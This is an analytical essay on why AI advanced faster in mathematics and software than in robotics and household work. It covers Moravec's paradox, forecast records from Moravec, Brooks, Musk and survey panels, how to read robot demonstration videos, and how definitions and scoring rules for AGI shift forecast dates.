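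*CogToM* (2026) tests whether models can work out what other people know, want or feel. For each kind of task, it compares the models' accuracy with how often two human experts agreed on the answer. The two measures were similar for most tasks, which supports Narayanan. On a smaller group of tasks, experts agreed more than 90% of the time while models averaged 30% to 80%, and models did worst on tasks about perception. Agreement between experts is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since people can also disagree because a question is vague. Still, Moravec's pattern looks more like an exception here than a general rule.

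Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, which AI researchers often repeat as established fact. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), for example, attributes the paradox to which skills mattered for survival. Narayanan suspects that reasoning depends on much older abilities and may not exist as a separate skill that a machine could learn without them.

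Language models complicate that view. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions written with the help of AI, Gwern (2026) asks whether language models' success without a body refutes the idea that human-level intelligence needs one. A model that has never handled an object disproved the unit distance conjecture, so at least some advanced reasoning doesn't require physical experience. But the model learned from text written by people with bodies, and it may have picked up some of what they knew about the physical world.

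### Forecasts made in advance

Moravec devised his evolutionary account after the event, so it should count for less than a forecast that could have failed. He began it with the words "in hindsight" and called the position "not hard to rationalize in evolutionary terms." He had also made the observation behind it before he wrote his book. In his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he wrote that seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning had been the hardest tasks to automate, and he attributed this to computers being up to a million times too slow.

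Moravec and Erdil also made real forecasts, which the table compares with what has happened so far.

| Forecast | Made in | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals by about 2010 | 1991 | No robot does these chores reliably |
| Robots gain human-like reasoning in 2030–2040, after learning to do chores | 1991 | AI reasons well, but robots still can't do most chores |
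| Chess and theorem proving come before locomotion, hand–eye coordination and social interaction | 1998 | Right about hand–eye coordination, but machines could walk and converse before they proved major theorems |
| Mathematics, software, digital art and parts of management come before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | 2024 | Right so far about mathematics and software |

In his 1991 schedule, Moravec expected robots to develop roughly as animals had, with reptile-like machines doing simple chores decades before robots could reason like people. It is surprising that he did not predict household robots would come last, since he had argued, in what is now called Moravec's paradox, that perception and movement were harder for machines than reasoning.

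Moravec predicted hardware more accurately. In 1998 he expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions a second before 2030, and the best graphics cards for home computers now perform about that many operations a second. But robots and chatbots can use the same chips, so cheaper computing doesn't explain why chatbots improved faster. He underestimated neural networks, which in 1991 he listed among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then failed on real problems. According to Huxiu's *He Was First to Predict the Course of AI 40 Years Ago* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, he says AI is broadly on the path he predicted but admits that he didn't expect neural networks to advance so quickly.

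Erdil's forecast has held up well, but it was not very demanding. A week before it appeared, OpenAI announced o3, a model that set records on tests of mathematics and programming. One could have predicted further progress in both by extending the trend, without knowing anything about evolution. Management would be a better test, because benchmarks still barely cover it.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) extends Erdil's ideas to about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Three AI models scored each task from 0 to 2 on four factors: how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much the task relies on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has a more efficient way of learning it. The index ranks management, science and engineering as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction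 as the hardest.

This result supports Erdil less than it seems to, because the instructions to the AI models described the theory and gave examples of how to apply it. The ranking therefore mostly shows what the theory implies, and it hasn't yet been compared with which tasks machines actually learn. The four factors also conflict, since jobs that relied more on knowledge that is hard to put into words tended to look easier to automate on the other three. Schaal's ranking correlates negatively with several made before ChatGPT, including a well-known one by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, so experts have already had to reverse some of their expectations.

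### Data, checking, cost of error and physical contact

The differences between domains suggest four other predictors. Machines might advance sooner where data is plentiful, success is easy to check, errors do little harm, or the work involves little physical contact. To compare these predictors, we need a date for each domain. Machines matched people at naming objects in photographs in about 2015. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and proved major open theorems in 2026. There is no such date yet for household work. As Newman wrote in September 2026, the public can see AI progress in work done on a computer, but progress with robots is still mostly confined to test sites and demonstration videos.

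The table scores each domain from 0 (unfavourable) to 2 (favourable). Driving, for example, gets 1 for data because recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful but recordings of rare events are scarce. Household work gets 1 for the severity of errors, which range from a dropped plate to an injury. The four domains form six pairs, and the last column shows how many pairs the predictor orders correctly, ties or orders incorrectly.

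| Predictor | Image recognition | Driving | Mathematics | Household work | Right / tied / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 / 1 / 1 |
| Easy checking | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 / 1 / 1 |
| Cheap errors | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 / 1 / 2 |
| Little physical contact | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 / 3 / 0 |
| Hard for people (Moravec) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 / 1 / 3 |

Moravec's paradox predicts the order worst, mainly because people find it so easy to recognise objects. The result depends partly on the dates used. If we date driving from 2026, when Waymo reached 14 cities, driving comes after mathematics. Data and checking then get five pairs right and none wrong, and Moravec's paradox gets three right and two wrong.

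These scores were assigned after the outcomes were known, and four domains are too few to establish a rule. Household work also scores badly on nearly every predictor, so it can't show which obstacle matters most. Narrower tasks that score well on some predictors and badly on others are more informative.

Comparing law with formal proof suggests that being able to check answers matters more than having more data, once a model has enough data to succeed occasionally. Before 2026, there was far more legal text than mathematics written in Lean, yet models have gone further with formal proofs, which a program can check.

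Models read analog clocks badly for years, even though the answers are easy to check, mistakes do little harm, and the task needs no physical contact. Those advantages are therefore not enough to ensure quick progress. Training on artificial clocks showed that a large amount of data isn't enough either if it lacks variety.

The harm that errors can cause seems to affect deployment more than capability, as it did with medical scans and driverless cars, and the same is likely to be true of robots that look after people. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine humanoids bringing coffee and clean sheets to the residents of a care home in 2036, and argue that this won't happen unless the robots are safe. A robot could learn every movement the job requires and still not be safe enough to work near a frail person.

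Warehouse robots show that progress is possible on tasks involving physical contact when failures are easy to detect and usually do little harm. This suggests that robots will be widely used to sort, pack and fold similar items before they are widely used for general housework. This is only partly a forecast, because the best evidence for that order already exists.

Management and plumbing would be a better test, because Erdil's rule and the checking rule predict different orders. Erdil expects AI to take over substantial parts of senior management before plumbing, because large organisations are new in evolutionary terms and managers vary greatly in ability. But a company may need years to find out whether a strategy was good, while a plumber can see at once whether a pipe still leaks. If ease of checking mattered most, robots could learn to repair pipes before AI could run a company well.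 They would still have to practise on real pipes, where each attempt is slow and mistakes can cause water damage.

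## Why do public expectations run ahead of progress in some domains and behind it in others?

Anyone can try a chatbot, but most people have never seen a working humanoid robot in person and know these machines only from videos their makers chose to publish. This helps explain why many people expected too much of robots. Expectations for mathematics, by contrast, were too low. In 2022, some of the world's most accurate forecasters gave AI about a one-in-forty chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in 2025.

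### What people can test for themselves

People who use a chatbot soon learn how well it handles their own questions, but they learn little about abilities they never use. Someone who asks a model to draft emails would barely notice if the next version could prove new theorems. The public also can't test models that companies haven't released. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's Olympiad problems, enough for gold. GPT-5, a different model, came out the next month. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, says a story then spread, mainly among journalists and academics, that GPT-5 was a massive failure and that progress had more or less stopped. Wiblin thought this was clearly wrong, and the proofs of 2026 have confirmed that view.

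Anyone in a city with driverless taxis can ride in one, and regular passengers learn their quirks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025. He also had to stand in front of an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house. People elsewhere have had to rely on company forecasts, and none of the 18 predictions by executives on Brooks's list that were due by 2025 had come true. Expectations of machine vision have depended more on test scores, which is why the forecast about radiologists was wrong.

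Brooks argues in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025) that humanoids also attract people by looking human, just as chatbots attract them by using human language. He blames some of the hype about chatbots on people confusing performance with competence, a mistake that is also easy to make with robots. You can safely assume that a person who folds a shirt could also fold a towel or pick up a dropped sock, but a robot that folds a shirt may be unable to do either.

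### How to read a robot demonstration

Five questions will usually show how much a robot video proves.

1. Who is controlling the robot? Tesla has shown its humanoid, Optimus, handing out bottles of water, but Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) reports that these demonstrations relied heavily on remote operators. A remotely controlled robot is still good evidence about hardware. If a person can tidy a room through it, its arms and hands are good enough for the job and only the software is missing.
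2. How fast is the video playing? Look for a label such as "4×", or for something that moves at a familiar speed, such as a person walking past. Then compare the robot's time with a person's.
3. Has the robot practised in that exact place? Brooks notes that humanoids dance and somersault on hard floors, using moves that they have practised for those conditions. Many of the "homes" in videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways.
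4. How many attempts did it take? A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of producing at least one good take in ten.
5. Does the video show the whole job without a cut? If each of five steps works half the time, an editor can easily join five good clips, but the robot would complete the whole job only about 3% of the time.

*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Elon Musk, who says many of other companies' humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines that wouldn't hold up in the real world. In October, Musk promised a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. Even a genuine video would not answer the fourth question. A published run of attempts, such as the 200 boxes that Generalist's robot folded in a row, is much better evidence.

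### Humanoid forecasts and the position in late 2026

| Forecast | Made in | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: one or two thousand Optimus robots working in Tesla's factories by 2025 | June 2024 | In January 2026, Musk said that the factories were not using Optimus "in a material way" |
| Musk: high production in 2026, hopefully, with robots for other companies | July 2024 | Early production has begun, with outside deliveries expected around the end of 2027 |
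| Musk: several thousand robots doing useful things by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | Electrek found no evidence that Tesla built even hundreds that year |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia: humanoids with human-level ability "this year" | January 2026 | No humanoid comes close to matching people across physical work |
| Morgan Stanley: nearly 1 billion humanoids by 2050 | 2025 | Makers shipped roughly 25,000 in the first half of 2026 |

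Musk's expected wait for Optimus deliveries is shrinking, but more slowly than time is passing. In July 2024 he hoped to supply other companies in 2026, at most 29 months away. By October 2026 the first outside deliveries were still about 14 months away, so the wait had shrunk by 15 months in 27. At that rate, deliveries would begin around the end of 2028. This estimate rests on only two forecasts, and Musk has not changed his latest schedule so far. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reported that he still expected large-scale production in late 2027.

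Basic problems remain unsolved. According to Lambert, Tesla still has to improve the robot's hands and its AI, and make sure it doesn't wear out after a month of use. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and unlike skin they can't heal. Tesla also lacks a fleet of working robots to collect data the way its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks.

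Huang's forecast was less confident than his one-line answer suggested. TechSpot (2026) reports that when asked how long humanoids would take to reach human-level ability, he said "this year". But he added that hands are very hard to build and that robots need a sense of touch. He expected whole-body movement to improve first, then grasping, and fine dexterity last. His other forecasts have been too vague for a delay to disprove. In January 2025 he said the "ChatGPT moment" for robotics was around the corner, and a year later he said it was "nearly here" (Fortune, 2026).

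Morgan Stanley's forecast can't be checked for decades, but we can calculate the growth it requires. The research firm IDC expects makers to ship more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, according to Phoenix's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Near 25,000 in First Half of Year* (2026), a Chinese report. Even if no robot ever wore out, shipments would then have to grow by about 34% a year for 20 years to reach a total of 1 billion. Brooks was surprised that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for any complex technology. He also mentions a chief executive who expects 10% of American households to have humanoids by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, roughly 17 times the worldwide shipments IDC expects that year.

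Humanoid robot shipments are growing quickly. IDC's figure for the first half of 2026 was more than five times its figure for a year earlier, and the firm has raised its 2030 forecast by about 50%. But counts vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone.

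Most of these robots are not doing the work that the forecasts describe. IDC found that 69% went to research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data, down from 83.8% in 2025. *Counterpoint: Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Up Nearly 300% in First Half of 2026* (Yang, 2026) gives another firm's estimate that 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Together, these two shares come to about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots, and many of those 4,000 are probably in trials.

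### A sceptic's record

On 1 January 2018, Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel. He has graded them every year since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, and Waymo was in only 14 cities in September 2026. He also predicted that AI's next big thing would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would come from research already under way. Language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

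Brooks now finds that his 2018 predictions were slightly too optimistic overall, though many readers thought them pessimistic at the time. He expected people to be using a conversational assistant with a good long-term memory by 2025, and he doesn't think any system yet qualifies. In Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven predictions early. One was that no robot in use before 2028 would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. Another was that none would be able to carry a package from a van into a house. He had hoped that governments would fund the research needed for care robots, but they did not.

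This is a good record, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. Someone who made one about every new technology would be right whenever the technology arrived late or never. Brooks also grades himself. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. By the end of 2024, he had written that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He didn't count his prediction as wrong, because remote workers help the cars and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. But when he settled the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services with remote help. By that standard, the 2032 prediction looks wrong by about eight years.

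One of his newer judgements has also held up poorly. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real taxi service. Tesla began public rides without an employee in the car that month, and its fleet has grown quickly since.

Brooks predicts that, up to 2036, robot hands in everyday use will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones, and that walking humanoids will be too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. He estimates that the danger from a falling robot rises with roughly the cube of its weight, so one twice as heavy would be eight times as dangerous. A lighter robot is safer but can't support an elderly person who stumbles. Brooks has a commercial interest in this debate, since his company Robust.AI makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

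### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in a relevant subject, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
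|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raise all four scores, so the forecasters made one large mistake about the speed of progress in language models rather than four separate ones. If the four results were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

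The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Both technologies need expensive equipment, so the pattern resembles the one in AI, where people expected too little of software and too much of robots. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

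AI researchers made the same kind of mistake. In 2021 Alexander Wei, then a doctoral student, forecast that the best model would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025 Wei, by then at OpenAI, announced the model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasters already knew that OpenAI's o3 had scored 24%, so they only had to predict one more year of progress. Even so, their forecasts were about 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking.

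### The 2025 swing in AGI timelines

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, often called timelines, shortened in early 2025 and then lengthened again. Wiblin traces the shortening to o1 and o3, OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. They could suddenly solve many problems that earlier models could not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

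At the start of 2025, the average forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in July 2031. By January 2026 it had moved to November 2033.

Wiblin gives several reasons for the change of mood. Many people had hoped that practice on mathematics and code would also make models better at tasks that are hard to check, such as organising an event, but it helped much less with those. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models also seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Companies could raise thinking time from almost nothing to about a minute, but there weren't enough chips to increase it another hundredfold for ordinary use.

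More reinforcement learning also looked likely to require a lot of computing power. A model may generate 10,000 tokens and receive feedback only on whether its final answer was right, whereas pretraining provides feedback on every token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that this kind of reinforcement learning may use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining.

Wiblin wasn't sure these arguments were right, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains. Progress in 2026 has justified his doubt for work that programs can check. The length of the software tasks that models can finish has kept growing at about the same pace as in 2025, and AI has proved famous theorems. The concern about messier work has held up better, since even the strongest models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.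 Both developments should affect timelines, but an average forecast date for AGI is hard to interpret when forecasters disagree about what counts as AGI.

### Money and attention

Company leaders have reasons to overpromise in every domain, so incentives alone can't explain why people overestimated AI progress in robotics and underestimated it in mathematics. But people can go on believing an exaggerated claim about a robot for years, whereas they stop believing one about a chatbot once they try the chatbot themselves.

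Tesla shows how such promises can help a company. In January 2025 it reported its first fall in annual car sales in a decade, along with revenue and profit margins below analysts' expectations. According to Fortune (2025), Musk spent little of the investor call on those results and instead talked about the future, saying Optimus could bring in "north of $10 trillion in revenue". Tesla's private targets were apparently more modest than its public ones. Musk told investors that the internal plan for 2025 was roughly 10,000 robots, but a CNN story carried by KRDO cites a report that Tesla aimed for at least 5,000, then cut the goal to 2,000 and later lowered it again.

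Nvidia, Huang's company, benefits from optimism about robots in general because it sells chips and software to many of the companies that build them. It can profit from their spending even if most of their robots never work well.

Funding rounds give a rough idea of how much investors have put into each domain. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024, and the humanoid maker Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025. These are single rounds, not totals, and large companies such as Tesla don't report their spending on robots separately.

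Valuations are often very high compared with sales. Brooks puts Waymo's annual revenue at about $350 million when it was considering selling shares at a valuation of around $100 billion, nearly 300 times as much. Figure's investors valued it at $39 billion, but they need not have expected it to succeed. If a successful company would be worth $1 trillion, a 4% chance of success would justify a price of $40 billion. Newspaper readers who see only the price may take it as a sign that household robots are nearly ready.

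Researchers and journalists also have incentives to publicize impressive demonstrations. A laboratory gets more credit for building the first robot to do a task than for measuring how often the robot fails, and a moving robot makes better television than a proof. At the CES trade show in January 2026, a crowd filmed a humanoid robot making a preprogrammed wave. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) describes the scene as one of "high spectacle and unclear utility".

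Exaggeration can also become a problem for companies once customers expect a working product. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which several founders of humanoid robot companies tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the start-up Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, a hand-held computer that Apple launched in 1993, years before the technology was good enough.

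## Must AGI include vision, driving and manual work, and how does the answer change forecasts?

Most definitions of AGI require vision, but few require driving or manual work. Requiring physical work probably makes forecast dates later, but how strict the definition is seems to affect them at least as much.

Without an agreed definition, people can't settle whether AGI already exists. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises both men. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI, but he instead used ten requirements from a bet, several of which are closer to superintelligence.

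### What the definitions require

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the paper Marcus worked on, defines AGI as AI that can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
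|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for these two models, and newer ones would probably do better. GPT-5's zero for storing memories means it could not keep learning from experience after training. Developers partly make up for this by giving a model very long inputs, such as a company's entire code. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they would fail on work that builds up over weeks.

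Vision counts for a tenth of the total AGI score. In one test, the system must identify the path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, but doesn't have to move the zip. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

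The first of Google DeepMind's two frameworks, *Levels of AGI* (2023), grades systems by how well they perform and the range of tasks they can do. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. The chatbots of 2024 were only "Emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled person. The framework's table, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2* (2024), includes only non-physical tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or their benchmarks, which leaves much to the company's discretion.

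The second framework comes from Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It has ten faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text and actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

Evaluators would give the same tests to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system outperformed. The faculties include perception, which covers counting objects and judging where they are, and generation, which covers controlling a body or a robot. Burnell and colleagues don't cover touch in detail because they think it is unclear how important touch is for intelligence, although they think it could help a robot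 cook.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether that includes physical work. Even if physical work counts, a system could meet the definition without doing any, as long as physical work made up less than half of the total value. Other definitions are much stricter about cognitive skills. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes one by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, which requires an AGI to beat the smartest people at every cognitive skill.

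Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a Metaculus question, contains one of the few definitions that explicitly require a robot. Longterm Wiki reproduces some of its conditions. The system must pass a Turing test in which the judges ask questions designed to expose it as a machine. Given suitable hardware, it must also follow written instructions to build a one-eighth-scale model Ferrari. In February 2026, robots that assembled IKEA furniture were still in early research, so the model car could well be the last condition AI meets.

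### Does general intelligence need a body?

One reason to leave physical skills out of the definition of AGI is that people who become paralysed don't lose their intelligence. Another is that AI could have some of its most important effects without robots, for example by attacking computer networks or taking over AI research.

The comparison with paralysis is imperfect because a paralysed person's brain can no longer move their muscles, whereas today's robots have working motors but lack the skill to use them well. Remotely operated robots show that much of what is missing is control, which the brain provides in people. Better hands would also help, but poor hardware doesn't justify leaving out motor skills altogether. Including motor control, as Burnell and colleagues do, better fits the aim of measuring everything a human mind does.

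Some researchers argue that a mind can't be general without a body. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023) cites Murray Shanahan's view that cognition exists to keep a body alive and is inseparable from it. That view is hard to reconcile with the theorems that language models, which have no bodies, have proved since then. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the more modest argument that a "physical AGI" would also use its actions to learn. For example, a robot can find out how heavy a box is by lifting it, even if nobody has written the weight down.

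Helen Toner objects that AGI used to mean AI able to do everything a person can. That history is a good reason for people to say which meaning they intend, but it can't show which is more useful. *Physical AI* sensibly argues that a system is general only relative to a stated range of tasks, a standard of performance and a budget. A cognitive definition is enough to forecast when AI could do most office work, but a forecast of when employers could do without human workers has to include driving, plumbing and care.

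### An average or the weakest ability?

Two people can agree on which abilities count and still disagree about how close a system is to AGI if they combine the scores differently. Suppose a system scores 95 for language, 95 for mathematics, 60 for vision, 80 for driving and 10 for robotics. Its average score is 68, its geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the scores) is about 53, and its minimum is 10.

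Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these as versions of one formula:

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, and *p* controls how much strong abilities can make up for weak ones. The result is the ordinary average when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* goes to −∞.

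| Rule | All five domains | Robotics rises from 10 to 20 | Robotics left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 68 | 70 | 82.5 |
| Geometric mean | 53 | 61 | 81 |
| Harmonic mean | 33 | 50 | 80 |
| Minimum | 10 | 20 | 60 |

Whether robotics counts matters more under a stricter rule. Leaving robotics out raises the average by 14.5 points and the minimum by 50.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the average for partial scores. They warn that it can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to store any memories, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. But their definition of AGI requires an average of 100%, which is as strict as using the minimum because a system can reach it only by scoring 100% on everything. The choice between average and minimum matters once the threshold is slightly lower. For example, a system with nine perfect scores and 51% for vision would average just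 over 95%.

The Metaculus question works like the minimum, since a system must meet every condition to pass. Burnell and colleagues avoid a single score, but their view is also closest to the minimum because they expect a system below the human median in even one faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks.

*Levels of AGI* and OpenAI's charter both use the word "most", so they follow neither rule. If the pass mark is 50 and the domains count equally, the made-up system qualifies by passing four of the five, and it would still qualify if its robotics score fell to zero.

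Fourati's own measure averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%, far below their ordinary averages. But these figures depend on a technical choice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. For the same reason, raising GPT-5's memory score to 30% would add only three points to its ordinary average but would lift its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. A strict rule can therefore reveal a serious weakness, but it is a poor guide to how much work remains.

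### How the dates differ

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a 50% chance that by 2116 people could build machines to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

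A job is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job, and the 69-year gap makes little sense. Both milestones include physical work, so that can't explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the later date to the time businesses need to adopt machines, but the question was only about whether people could build them. Some researchers may have thought about adoption anyway, or found it easier to imagine a machine doing a task than replacing a surgeon.

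AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers to both questions and finds that the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These forecasts came before reasoning models and are now out of date. The dates were already getting earlier quickly, since answers to the same two questions a year before had given 2060 and 2164.

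The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), leaves out physical work. In April and May, a panel of experts considered a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Including the chance that it doesn't happen, the experts' figures imply a probability of only about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

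Forecasts of narrower or less strict milestones are much earlier. The table puts them alongside the surveys.

| Milestone | Includes physical work? | Median date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI (Metaculus) | No | August 2027 | October 2025 |
| AI replaces human programmers at AI companies (Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project) | No | 2028 | April 2026 |
| A score above 95% on the ten cognitive abilities (Adam Khoja) | No | End of 2028 | October 2025 |
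| General AI that can also build the model car (Metaculus) | Yes | April 2033 | February 2026 |
| AI beats people at every task (AI researchers) | Yes | 2047 | 2023 |
| AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation (expert panel) | No | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| Machines can do every occupation (AI researchers) | Yes | 2116 | 2023 |

The Kokotajlo forecast comes from a Korean article, *Will the "AGI 2027" Forecast Be Scored?* (Lee, 2026). Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, gave his forecast in the article he wrote with Laura Hiscott. He also put the chance of passing 95% by the end of 2030 at 80%. Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning is the only remaining weakness that will need a breakthrough, one on the scale of the first reasoning models.

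The expert panel's date is 17 years later than Metaculus's, but it should be earlier if physical work were the main reason for late dates. The panel's standard is very demanding, because AI would fail it by falling short in a single occupation. The two groups of forecasters also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definition. The best estimate of the effect of physical work comes from comparing the two Metaculus questions. In October 2025, the forecast for the general version was October 2033, about six years later than for the weak one. This six-year difference overstates the effect, because the general version also has harder cognitive tests.

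The experts' date may also be too late. Their median forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to expect milestones sooner than the surveys imply in software, but not in physical work, where company leaders have been wrong by years.

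A forecast of AGI can't be scored if it doesn't define the term. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Lee notes that Benaich grades the report's predictions every year and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them come true. He can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027", which states no conditions.

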